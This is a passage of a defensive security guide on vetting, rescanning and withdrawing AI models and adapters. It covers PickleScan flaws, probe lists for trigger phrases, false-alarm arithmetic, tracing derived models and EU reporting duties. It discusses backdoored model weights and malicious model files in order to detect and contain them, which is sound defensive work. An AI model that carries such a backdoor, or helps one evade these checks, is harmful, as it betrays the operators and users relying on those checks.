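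A sensible rule is for the company to wait seven days before adopting a new public base model or library, and to let the head of security shorten the wait for an urgent fix. The company can screen the files during the wait. The seven days should start when the company first records the exact hash, not when the repository or version label appeared, because an attacker can point an old label at new files, as happened in the March 2025 GitHub attack. The platform could scan new uploads immediately and keep them off its trending list for a week.

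### The decision record and official guidance

The decision needs its own record, kept with the verdicts in write-once storage. The record should show someone who wasn't involved what the approver knew and why the version passed. The closest official guidance is NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which lists recommendations for organisations that build or acquire models. The last column compares these recommendations with the company's record.

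| Field | Entry for the company's adapter | Closest recommendation from Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 5be17c04a9f3 | Verify integrity and origin before use |
| Configuration | c7d2049be61a: 4-bit base model, separate adapter, normal cache | Verify configuration parameters before use |
| Test versions | Release of each scanner, hash of the probe list, random settings | Document the tests |
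| Verdicts | "No trigger found with these 200 phrases", and each other result | Record every issue found |
| Thresholds | The value for each test, and the date the company set it | Define criteria for security checks |
| Open risks | Only the contractor's word for the training data | Note data of unknown origin |
| Exceptions | None | Justify any requirement that is relaxed or waived |
| Outcome and reason | Release with limits, because the assistant can look up orders | Keep the reasons for choosing the model |
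| Limits | Permissions, network rules and rollout stages | Outside the document's scope |
| Approver | Head of security, who did not order the adapter | Consider human approval above a risk threshold |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval, or at any change to the configuration | No expiry date; retest after retraining |

Booth and colleagues include "adaptation layers" among the components to verify, scan and test, which covers adapters like the contractor's. They describe the document as a starting point, not a checklist. They set no acceptable detection or false alarm rate and don't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. The company therefore has to choose its own thresholds, limits and expiry dates, and an auditor can't judge those choices just by checking compliance with NIST.

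An approval should expire because it rests on the tests and threats known on the day it was given. When it expires, the company should review the decision, and the version should stop running if nobody renews the approval. An automatic reminder two weeks earlier would keep the support service from shutting down because someone forgot the date.

Microsoft and NVIDIA published industry advice in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that they recommend checking a model's origin before its behaviour and recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. The company's table follows this advice by allowing an unsigned version to run only with limits.

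More detailed federal guidance is still unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the government's standard security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence.") NIST plans guidance for five uses, including adapting and using language models, which would fit the company's assistant. So far it lists only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST's separate guide to AI and cybersecurity, is also not final; NIST reports that it is reviewing public comments.

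NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop supports keeping fuller records than the 2024 document requires. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources, identities and third-party dependencies. The company can keep these records by linking each decision record to the version record and to a list of the systems and accounts that use the configuration.

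## Re-checking stored versions when tests change

The contractor's adapter is now in production, and its decision record lists every test it passed. Write-once storage keeps its files from changing, but each result came from one version of a test, and a later version may detect a problem in the same files.

### Why an unchanged file can need a new verdict

The most urgent reason to re-check stored files is a flaw in the scanner. If a scanner has been skipping or misreading certain files, its passing results for them are very little evidence that they are safe. Everyone who relied on those results needs to scan the files again once a corrected scanner is released.

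A scanner that worked as intended can also gain new rules. Protect AI launched four detection modules between October 2024 and April 2025, and worked through more than 200 outside reports of weaknesses in model files. A pass from September 2024 reflects none of that work. ClamAV used to miss attacks in pickle files, but Cisco, which maintains it, has since released an update that detects harmful code in .pt and .pkl files, two common model formats. Changing a threshold can also change a result. An adapter that scored 0.45 and passed under a limit of 0.5 would fail if the limit dropped to 0.4.

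Some tests don't exist until somebody publishes an attack. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that after researchers disclosed a flaw in the Keras format, Hugging Face announced new Protect AI definitions and cited that flaw as an example of what they detect. The Mir2k uploads gave platforms a reason to start comparing the stated and actual length of GGUF files. A platform that adds this check in December 2026 should also apply it to the files it accepted in October.

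Policy can change while the tests stay the same. Suppose the company used to allow an adapter to comply with up to 5% of harmful requests and now allows up to 2%. An old result of 3% is still correct, but it now counts as a fail.

Verdicts from outside services can change without notice. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, runs files through many antivirus engines and reports how many flag each file as malicious. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared its reports on the same Android apps from 27 September and 8 November 2019. In those six weeks, some engines joined the reports, some dropped out, and others changed their verdicts on files that hadn't changed. For one app, the total stayed the same because one engine switched from harmless to malicious and another did the reverse. A stored total would not have shown this change, so the record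 should keep each engine's result.

### The PickleScan flaws of 2025

PickleScan is a good example of how quickly a pass on a pickle file can go out of date. JFrog found three flaws in it, each with a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains what went wrong in each case:

- CVE-2025-10155: the scanner stopped with an error on some pickle files that PyTorch would load normally. It didn't fall back on its ordinary pickle analysis, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) points out.
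- CVE-2025-10156: the scanner stopped with an error on some archives that PyTorch would still open, and returned no results.
- CVE-2025-10157: the scanner rated some dangerous functions as merely "suspicious".

JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31. JFrog dates the fix to 2 September, but the release list on the package site piwheels, *picklescan*, gives 8 September for version 0.0.31. The first CVE record followed on 17 September, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), and JFrog published a detailed account with working examples on 2 December.

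The new release fixed the scanner but did not change the verdicts already on record. A file that passed version 0.0.30 in August needed another scan because that version could have missed an attack that used one of the three flaws, though the file was probably harmless, as most files are. The files at greatest risk were those that arrived after the details became public and were scanned with an outdated copy of PickleScan.

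A platform had to rescan only three groups of pickle files: those where the scanner had found nothing, those it had rated suspicious, and those where the scan had failed. The flaws affected only files that the scanner treats as pickle, so verdicts on safetensors files still stood, including those on the company's adapter. Files that version 0.0.30 had already rated dangerous didn't need another scan either.

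The last group, versions whose scan failed, is easy to overlook. PickleScan exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A script that treats every code except 1 as a pass will approve files whose scan failed. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model and stop its distribution if an automated scan fails for any reason. A platform that already did this would have been much less exposed to the first two flaws, because a file that made the scanner fail would have stayed blocked.

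Important fixes came both before and after version 0.0.31. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes an earlier flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) and AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describe two later ones.

| Version with the fix | Release date | What it fixed | Passes that need another scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 | An error in how the scanner read pickle instructions | Version 0.0.26 and earlier |
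| 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 | The three flaws that JFrog found | Version 0.0.30 and earlier |
| 1.0.1 | 2 February 2026 | CVE-2026-53874 | Version 1.0.0 and earlier |
| 1.0.4 | 2 March 2026 | CVE-2026-53873 | Version 1.0.3 and earlier |

So a pickle file scanned in July 2025 needed four more scans in less than seven months. The August flaw also affected ModelScan, another open-source scanner, and Hugging Face's online pickle scanner. A team that used both PickleScan and ModelScan would have seen the same malicious file pass both.

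Waiting for an advisory before rescanning is risky. PickleScan 1.0.1 came out on 2 February 2026, but the CVE record for the flaw it fixed appeared on 17 June, 135 days later. PickleScan had nine releases in the six months after version 0.0.31, about one every 19 days. It's simpler to rescan pickle files after every release than to work out which releases matter.

### Three kinds of re-check

Re-checks differ enormously in cost, depending on whether they need only the old results, the files, or the running model.

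The least demanding kind of re-check reassesses stored findings. Palo Alto Networks does this for container images, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. An image doesn't change once it is built, so one scan can produce a lasting list of the software inside. When a new flaw is reported, the service checks the list against the report without fetching or scanning the image again, as Palo Alto Networks' *Scan re-evaluation process* explains. It also checks periodically whether a file it once considered harmless has since been found to be malicious. Cortex XDR, one of the company's products, repeats the reassessment every 24 hours.

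Even for container images, some findings need a new scan. The service looks for secrets, such as passwords left in a file, only during a scan. If an update to the scanning engine makes it better at recognising passwords, the service has to scan the image again to find any it missed, because the old list of software doesn't include them.

A software inventory works because software has named parts with version numbers, and people announce flaws by name and number, such as a certain library before version 2.3. Weights have no named parts, so when a researcher finds a new kind of backdoor, somebody nearly always has to examine the numbers in the contractor's adapter again or run the model.

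Still, an organisation can reassess more than it might expect if it keeps the raw results as well as the verdicts:

- The names of the functions that each pickle file imports. Hugging Face already displays these beside each file. If a scanner's authors add a function to their list of dangerous ones, a database search finds every stored file that imports it.
- The stated and actual length of each weights file.
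- The hash and text of every chat template, so that staff can search for a phrase from a newly reported attack.
- Scores, such as the 20 weight statistics for an adapter. A new threshold or a newly fitted classifier can use the old numbers.
- The model's replies to test prompts. A better judge can grade the same replies again.
- The base model and training data in the lineage record. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, staff can find the adapters trained on it.

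Scanning the stored files again takes more work than the previous method, but it doesn't require running the model. It is necessary after a fix like the one in PickleScan 0.0.31, because the old scanner may have failed to extract the right information.

Rerunning the model takes by far the most compute. The tester can't tell from old replies how an adapter would react to an untried phrase, so adding probe phrases requires new runs, as does improving the trigger scanner. If the only change to the test is a longer list of phrases, the tester can run just the new ones.

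### Changing a test safely

A new version of a test may catch a new attack but stop catching an old one, or it may flag thousands of harmless files. The following procedure keeps a bad update from damaging the record.

1. Fix the new test. Record its version, rules, thresholds and random settings, and hash any list of prompts or phrases it uses.
2. Run the old and new tests side by side on a reference set of known good and known bad versions.
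3. Find the affected verdicts. Search the records by test version, file format and result.
4. Rank them by exposure, which means how many people or systems use the version and how much damage it could do.
5. Re-test in that order, after checking that the stored files still match their manifest.
6. Record both results. Add the new verdict, with the reason for the re-test, and leave the old one in place.

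The reference set should include harmless versions of the kinds that the organisation stores. The harmful versions can come from past attacks, published research, or adapters that the team has backdoored itself. All of them belong in isolated storage, marked so that no production system can load them.

Totals can hide a loss. Here is an invented result for 100 known bad versions:

| | New test flags it | New test doesn't flag it |
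|---|---|---|
| Old test flags it | 74 | 4 |
| Old test doesn't flag it | 14 | 8 |

The new test finds 88 of the 100, and the old one found 78. But the new test misses four that the old one caught, and somebody should find out why before switching. If the four share a feature, such as a file format, the team can keep the old test for those files. Running the tests on known good versions is just as important, because an increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would give the platform another 1,000 alarms.

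The comparison should also count how often each test fails to give an answer. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at eBay, compared three open-source scanners, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, on 170 test files. The team hashed every file first, fixed the scanner versions, worked offline and kept the output of all 510 runs, which makes the study a good model for a reference set. The files fell into 145 groups of near-copies, and 135 of these had a known answer (70 malicious and 65 harmless).

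ModelScan classified 67 of the 135 groups, all correctly. It gave no verdict on the other 68, of which 48 were malicious, so a platform that treated "no alarm" as a pass would have let in more than two-thirds of the malicious groups. ModelAudit gave a verdict on all 135 and caught all 70 malicious groups, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

Lan and colleagues explain that ModelAudit and Fickling flag anything that could run code, even if it is harmless, so some of these false alarms reflect a stricter policy. The researchers built all the files for the study, so a real collection would probably give different rates. Still, the results show how much can change when a team replaces one reputable scanner with another. They also show the benefit of a backup scanner, since both other scanners caught all 48 malicious groups on which ModelScan returned no verdict.

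PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* describes a tool in which a timeout or reading error lowers the verdict, so an unfinished scan can't be reported as clean.

The results fit naturally into a table with one row for each artefact version and one column for each test version. This one shows four invented adapters on the platform:

| Adapter version | PickleScan 0.0.30 | PickleScan 0.0.31 | PickleScan 1.0.4 | Probe list with 200 phrases | Probe list with 260 phrases |
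|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8d03f1b6e27a (pickle, in use) | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | No trigger found | Due this week |
| 1fa94c70d835 (pickle, in use) | Scan failed | Dangerous function | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| c260be9817f4 (pickle, not in use) | Nothing found | Not run | Due before next use | No trigger found | Due before next use |
| 74e5a0d92b1c (safetensors, in use) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No trigger found | No trigger found |

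The second adapter should never have been in use, since its first scan failed. If staff had overwritten that result in September 2025, nobody could later tell whether the old scanner had missed something or the platform had ignored an error. The third adapter has a pass from 0.0.30 but no newer result. A page that displayed only "passed" would make it look as safe as the first.

### What re-checking costs the platform

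The figures below assume that a file scan takes 10 seconds, a full set of model tests takes one hour on a graphics processor (GPU), and a GPU costs $2 an hour. They also assume that the platform stores 100,000 adapters and that people use 2,000 of them.

| Re-check | All 100,000 adapters | The 2,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess stored findings | Minutes of database time | Seconds |
| Scan the files again | 278 hours of computing | 5.6 hours |
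| Rerun the model tests | 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 | 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000 |

Ten machines could scan all the files in 28 hours, so the platform can rescan everything whenever a scanner changes. If the share of pickle files among the adapters matches what Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, about 9,300 of them are pickle files. One machine could rescan only those in about 26 hours after a PickleScan release.

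The 10-second assumption is the right order of magnitude for a slow scanner. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the median scan took 0.06 seconds with Fickling, 0.96 seconds with ModelAudit and 14.3 seconds with ModelScan. At those speeds, scanning 100,000 files would take about 2, 27 and 397 hours. Lan and colleagues used small test files and didn't record the processor or memory, so a platform should time its own scanner on its own files.

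Rerunning model tests on every adapter each month would cost $2.4 million a year. Rerunning them only when a test changes, and only on the adapters in use, would cost $16,000 a year, assuming four changes a year.

The platform can delay re-checking the other 98,000 adapters, as long as nobody can load one that has passed only the old tests. It can mark them "re-check before use" and run the new tests when somebody requests one. The first user then waits an hour, which is tolerable for an adapter that nobody has requested for months. This works for adapters that run on the platform's own servers. For downloads, the platform can repeat the file scan before it releases the files, and show the date and version of each model test on the adapter's page.

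Within the 2,000, the order should depend on the possible damage. An adapter with 50 users that can read private email may deserve to come before one with 5,000 users that writes poems. Severity scores for a scanner flaw can't determine this order. JFrog rated all three PickleScan flaws 9.3 out of 10, but the rating doesn't depend on how many pickle files a platform stores or who runs them.

ReversingLabs, which sells information about malware, prioritizes its antivirus rescans in a similar way. It rescans files of special interest 24 hours after they first appear, and files from several sources each time somebody submits them. It also rescans a file before possibly adding it to its list of safe files, unless it has had at least two scans in the past 14 days. The extra check makes sense because people will look less closely at a file once it is on that list.

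### How repeated tests create false alarms

Rerunning every test each month might seem the cautious choice, but it produces alarms even if nothing has changed. If a test has a false alarm rate f and its errors are independent from one run to the next, the chance that it flags a harmless version at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 1% and k = 12, this is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Over a year, the platform's monthly test would flag around 11,400 harmless adapters at least once and raise about 12,000 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 6,000 hours.

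The company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it chose more sensitive tests. Five tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate and run every quarter, would have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a harmless adapter within a year.

Errors are not always independent, though. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling gave the same result every time in Qin and colleagues' experiments. If such a scanner wrongly flags a file in January, it will wrongly flag it again in February, and the platform learns nothing more from scanning the same version twelve times than from scanning it once. DITTO, a scanner in the same study that uses a language model, can vary from run to run, so the researchers tested it three times and reported the average. Tests that sample a model's replies also vary unless the tester fixes the random settings.

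Most model tests fall between these extremes. Some harmless adapters score near the threshold and pass on some runs but fail on others, while the rest pass every time. The platform can measure this by running the test ten times on a few hundred adapters it believes are harmless.

A confirmation rule removes most of the random false alarms. Suppose the platform retests each flagged adapter twice and holds it only if at least one retest also flags it. If errors are independent between runs, the 1,000 false alarms in each round would fall to about 20. The detection rate would drop only from 88% to 87%, and the retests would cost about $4,000. If the same adapters set off false alarms every time, the rule would remove none of those alarms, and the platform would need a different test.

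The platform has to choose the rule for repeat tests in advance, because someone who repeats a failed test until it passes can get almost anything through. A bad adapter that the test flags 88% of the time has a 32% chance of passing at least once in three more tries.

The passage of time alone is therefore a poor reason to repeat a test on stored weights. A monthly run on the reference set is more useful, because it shows whether the test itself still works after changes to drivers or libraries, and it takes few resources. Models behind an API are an exception, because regular testing is one of the few ways to notice that the provider has changed them.

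### How existing services re-check

Hugging Face scans files at each commit, which works well when files change. But updating a scanner doesn't create a commit, so the label on an adapter left unedited since July 2025 may still reflect that month's scanner. The page shows only the most severe label from several scanners, so users can't tell from the label which scanner produced it or when.

In October 2025, Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal. xcid and bquintero (2025) announced in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal was continuously scanning more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the process they describe is more limited. When somebody opens a page, Hugging Face looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database and shows any verdict it finds, without sending the file. VirusTotal has probably never seen the hash of a newly trained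 adapter, and if so, the lookup finds nothing, which isn't the same as a clean result.

A lookup can also return an old verdict. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) used 25.1 million VirusTotal reports that researchers had requested between December 2015 and May 2016. Some of the scans in those reports dated from as early as May 2006, because requesting a report didn't trigger a new scan. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which covers 67,453 agent skills, marks 233 VirusTotal results as stale and 1,580 as missing.

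Users can ask VirusTotal to re-analyze a file it already has by sending the file's hash. VirusTotal's *Request a file rescan (re-analyze)* asks anyone planning to rescan more than 50,000 files a day to get in touch first, so the platform could rescan 100,000 adapters over two days without doing so. The company shouldn't upload its contractor's private adapter, because VirusTotal makes submissions available to its community.

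Those new results may differ from the old ones because the scanner has improved. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan. That should improve its verdicts on model files, but a VirusTotal pass and a PickleScan pass may then come from the same tool.

Other services run on a schedule. JFrog's Xray scans public models every few hours, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. Google's daily search for orphaned models checks who controls a model's name, not what its files contain. Aqua Security, which scans container images, ended automatic full rescans because of their load and cost, according to its *Product Update*. Customers can still start a full rescan by hand, but those who relied on the automatic ones now have to schedule their own.

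Cisco's DefenseClaw checks the skills, plugins and tool servers that an AI agent uses. Cisco's *Periodic rescan* explains that, by default, it takes a new snapshot of each one every hour, scans it, and compares the contents and findings with a stored baseline. It raises an alert if something has changed, but it doesn't treat a new scanner version as a change. If an updated scanner finds a problem in an old skill, the operator gets an alert about a new finding and has to work out that it came from the scanner update. If the updated scanner finds nothing, there is no alert, so the operator can't tell from the alerts alone which skills the new version has checked.

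Palo Alto Networks keeps fuller records for AI models. *Viewing Scan Results* lists what the company logs for each scan, including the scanner's version, the number of active rules, and the number of files skipped. A scan that didn't finish gets the result "ERROR" rather than "ALLOWED" or "BLOCKED". With these fields, staff could find every model that passed an old scanner or had files skipped. But the number of active rules doesn't identify which rules were active, so the company should also save the list.

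The log's example of a model version is "main", which doesn't identify exact files. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a better identifier used elsewhere in the product, a fingerprint computed from the model's contents. The product attaches later scans of the same contents to the same version. Staff can also list models last scanned before a given date. But if two teams scan the same model under different names, the system treats it as two models, and a re-check ordered under one name would miss the other.

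The company has one adapter and a short list of tests, so a spreadsheet with the version of each test is enough. Somebody should subscribe to the release notices for every scanner and rerun the file scans, which take seconds, after each release. When the probe list or the trigger scanner changes, the company reruns that test on the exact production configuration. When the approval expires after 90 days, the company also checks for test versions it has missed. If a re-test fails, the company treats the finding as it would for a new version, except that customers are already using this one.

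## Withdrawing a version that fails

A version in production is harder to withdraw than an upload that nobody uses yet, because copies are running in memory, people may have built other models from it, and customers may have acted on its answers.

### The steps and how fast to take them

1. Confirm the finding. Check that the tested files match the manifest, then apply the retest rule chosen in advance. If the finding is harmful code, block first and confirm afterwards.
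2. Block new loads by hash. Before opening a version, the loading script compares the hash of every file with a list of withdrawn hashes. The list should include the harmful file as well as the whole version, because changing one word of the readme creates a new version around the same weights. It should leave out harmless files that other versions share, such as a standard tokenizer.
3. Stop the running copies or roll back to another configuration. The block has to come first, or servers that restart automatically will load the same version again.
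4. Trace everything made from the version, including merged models, converted copies and generated content.
5. Notify the people who use it, its maker, and any authority that the law names.
6. Decide whether past outputs need review.

The targets below are illustrative and run from the first alarm unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | Harmful code that runs on loading | Suspected backdoor in the weights |
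|---|---|---|
| Block new loads | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Running copies | Isolate the machines within 1 hour | Remove access to tools and private data within 1 hour; roll back on confirmation, or after 4 hours if the question is still open |
| Confirm | 1 day, on an isolated copy | 4 hours |
| Trace derived versions | 1 day | 2 days |
| Notify users | 1 day | 1 day after confirmation |
| Review the past | Start with network logs and passwords, the same day | Search past replies within 2 days |

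Harmful code does its damage as soon as it runs, so stopping the model afterwards doesn't undo it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to treat the whole machine as compromised, wipe it before logging into anything from it, and replace every password and access token it held. Browser sessions also need cancelling, because a stolen session can let an attacker bypass two-step login. HiddenLayer also recommends searching old network logs for connections to the attacker's addresses, which can reveal other infected machines. An organisation that wants to investigate should copy the disk before wiping it.

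A backdoor in the weights can act only through the model's outputs, so cutting off tools and private data removes most of the danger while staff run the retests. The platform can't do this for every alarm, because most of its alarms are false. It should apply its confirmation rule before blocking an adapter over a behavioural test, but block immediately if a file scan finds a password-stealing program.

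A notice to users should give the exact hashes of the withdrawn files, the finding, the strength of the evidence and what to do next. If the finding is a working trigger phrase, the public notice should leave the phrase out for a while, since anyone who read it could use it against copies that are still running. People who run the model need the phrase to search their own logs, so the platform can send it to them privately.

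Past outputs need review if the fault could have changed them and somebody might still rely on them. Staff should review generated code first because it may still be running. If they know the trigger, they can search old conversations for it. Otherwise they have to search the replies for signs of harm, such as unfamiliar addresses, and will probably miss some.

### Choosing a version to roll back to

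Rolling back to the previous version without re-checking it against the current tests could leave the same fault in place, since that version may have passed only the older tests. For example, if the contractor trained both adapters on the same data, both may have the same backdoor.

The company should therefore run each new test on its fallback and production configurations at the same time. It should also roll back the whole configuration, not just the adapter. If no configuration has current verdicts, the safest fallback is to use no model and give customers prepared answers or connect them to a human agent.

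### Why a hub takedown leaves copies behind

When a hub removes a repository, it stops new downloads from that address but does not delete files that people have already downloaded or copies on other sites. For example, a model remained on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k and timdedid repositories.

The same material can also return under another name. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign that Bitdefender found, in which a fake antivirus app fetched malware from a Hugging Face repository. After the takedown, a new repository appeared with different icons and the same malicious code. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six repositories related to the Privacy Filter imitation, all under a different account name, so a block on the original name would have missed them.

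Blocking by hash catches an exact copy under any name, but it fails if the attacker changes a single byte. The Android campaign made more than 6,000 commits in less than a month. If those commits changed the malware file, each blocked hash would soon have been out of date. After blocking the hash, staff should search for the same script, account and network addresses.

When an attack depends on an outside server, shutting down that server can also stop the attack in copies that no hub can remove, as long as the server's address in the code doesn't change. Ali and Case found a model that gave an attacker remote control through a server hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS). They reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days, and the server to AWS, which also took action.

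### Tracing derived models

The search starts with the failed version and finds every record that names it as a parent, base model or source of training data. It then repeats the search for each version it has found, and stops when a round finds nothing new. What a derived item inherits depends on the fault:

| Derived item | If the original file contained harmful code | If the original weights contained a backdoor |
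|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same code | Same backdoor |
| Converted or quantised copy | Usually free of the code, but the converting machine may be infected | Backdoor may survive |
| Merged model | Usually free of the code, with the same risk to the merging machine | Backdoor may survive |
| Model trained further | Usually free of the code, with the same risk to the training machine | Backdoor may survive |
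| Model trained on the original's outputs | Free of the code, unless the outputs include it | May have picked up the behaviour, especially from a shared base model |

If the parent model had a confirmed backdoor, staff should immediately block the versions derived from it, then test each one. Blocking the parent's hash will stop only exact copies, because each derived version has its own files.

### How widely people use flagged models

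Nguyen and colleagues show how much tracing a single hub might need. They studied all 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in Protect AI's public Insights DB as of January 2026. The flags covered code that could run when a file loads, unsafe operations that could run when the model answers, and backdoors built into a model's architecture. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, followed the base-model tags on Hugging Face to find derivatives, and looked for the names in the code of Spaces (hosted apps).

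| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 code locations in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 deployed applications |

One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those 24 had moved to safetensors, and most had no scan result. Across the study, 43 of the 419 derivatives were also flagged. The search relied on tags that uploaders fill in, so it would have missed any derivative whose uploader left the tag out.

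A flag may mean only that a file can run code, not that the file is malicious. The flagged model with the most references (976) was a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself. A program may name a model without ever loading it, and the reference may be older than the flag. On the other hand, the search missed private code and programs that build a model's name while running.

To find out whether developers verify these models, the researchers examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They traced each model name to the function that used it. Some programs tested a condition before the download, but only to choose between models or check for a saved copy. The researchers found no check of a hash, a signature or the model's origin in any of the recurring patterns.

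The study also covered 554 places where programs loaded a flagged model through one of five common libraries. In 553 of them, the code would have let the flagged problem take effect. Of these, 261 left out or turned off the library's protection against harmful pickle files, and 272 used a function with no such protection. The other 20 involved code that could run inside Keras or TensorFlow models. The scanner's flags may be wrong, so this doesn't mean that 553 programs were dangerous.

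These results suggest that a warning on a model's page has little effect on programs that load the model by name, because nobody reads the page when the program runs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend putting the warning or an approval step in the download function. The platform can do this on its own servers by refusing requests for withdrawn files and returning the reason with the error.

### Deleting, marking or locking away the files

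Write-once storage preserves evidence, but a withdrawn file can be dangerous or even illegal to keep. Because the record and the files don't have to be kept for the same length of time, these two concerns conflict less.

| Option | What users see | What investigators keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files and the page | "Not found" | Nothing | A withdrawal looks like an outage, and a stranger may be able to reuse the name |
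| Mark the version but leave the files available | A warning | Everything | People can ignore the warning, and programs may never show it |
| Mark the version and restrict the files | The reason, date, hashes and any replacement | Everything | Somebody has to guard the files |

The best default is to mark the version as withdrawn and restrict access to its files. Investigators may need the original to find related attacks, test a better scanner or settle a dispute with the contractor. They should open it only on isolated machines and log who had access.

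The law sometimes requires a company to delete generated content or a model. A customer whose personal details appear in a generated answer may have a right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos. A company can't comply with such an order unless its lineage records show which models used the data.

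To allow for later deletion, the company encrypts the files of each version with a separate key from the start and keeps the keys outside write-once storage. Destroying one key makes that version unreadable in every encrypted copy, including backups, without weakening the protection on other versions. A lawyer should confirm that this satisfies the particular deletion order. The company keeps a record of the hashes, verdicts, reason and deletion date. The hash of a very short text, such as a phone number, may also have to be deleted, because somebody could recover the number by hashing every possible one.

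Child sexual abuse material needs separate handling. US law requires online providers to report it to a national clearinghouse and preserve the reported material for a year, so staff should not delete it on their own initiative or pass it around as evidence.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, sets the tightest new deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send a first warning, and 72 hours to follow it with a fuller notification. They must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe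 incident.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the severe incidents that must be reported include someone introducing or running malicious code in a product, according to TechTarget. This reporting duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

A company whose assistant runs only on its own website is probably not a manufacturer under this law, but one that sells an app containing the assistant probably is. According to Linklaters' summary of draft guidance, anyone who makes or commissions a "substantial modification" to somebody else's product also becomes the manufacturer. Organisations that support open-source projects must report only to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), so hosting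 strangers' adapters probably doesn't create a duty to report.

*Article 20* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) will require providers of high-risk AI systems that break the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall them, and to inform distributors and deployers. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, but not normally an ordinary customer-support assistant. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

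The start date for Article 73, on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, is less clear. The amended *Article 113* doesn't postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but it postpones the rules that define a high-risk system, so there may be little to report before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission had consulted on guidance for these reports but not published a final version.

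Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image system can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct reported misuse. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, since nobody can recall an open model from every user's computer.

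| EU duty | Status on 5 December 2026 | The company | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act | In force | Only if it sells a product containing the assistant | For its own software products, such as a desktop app |
| Report personal data breaches under the GDPR, generally within 72 hours | In force | Yes, unless harm to people is unlikely | Same |
| Prevent and correct banned sexual content | In force | Not relevant to a text-only support assistant | Possibly, for image models it runs |
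| Act on known illegal uploads under the Digital Services Act | In force | No, because it hosts nobody else's files | Yes, or it risks liability |
| Correct or withdraw high-risk systems | Not yet | No | No |

Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces the clause by which the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules for platforms unchanged.

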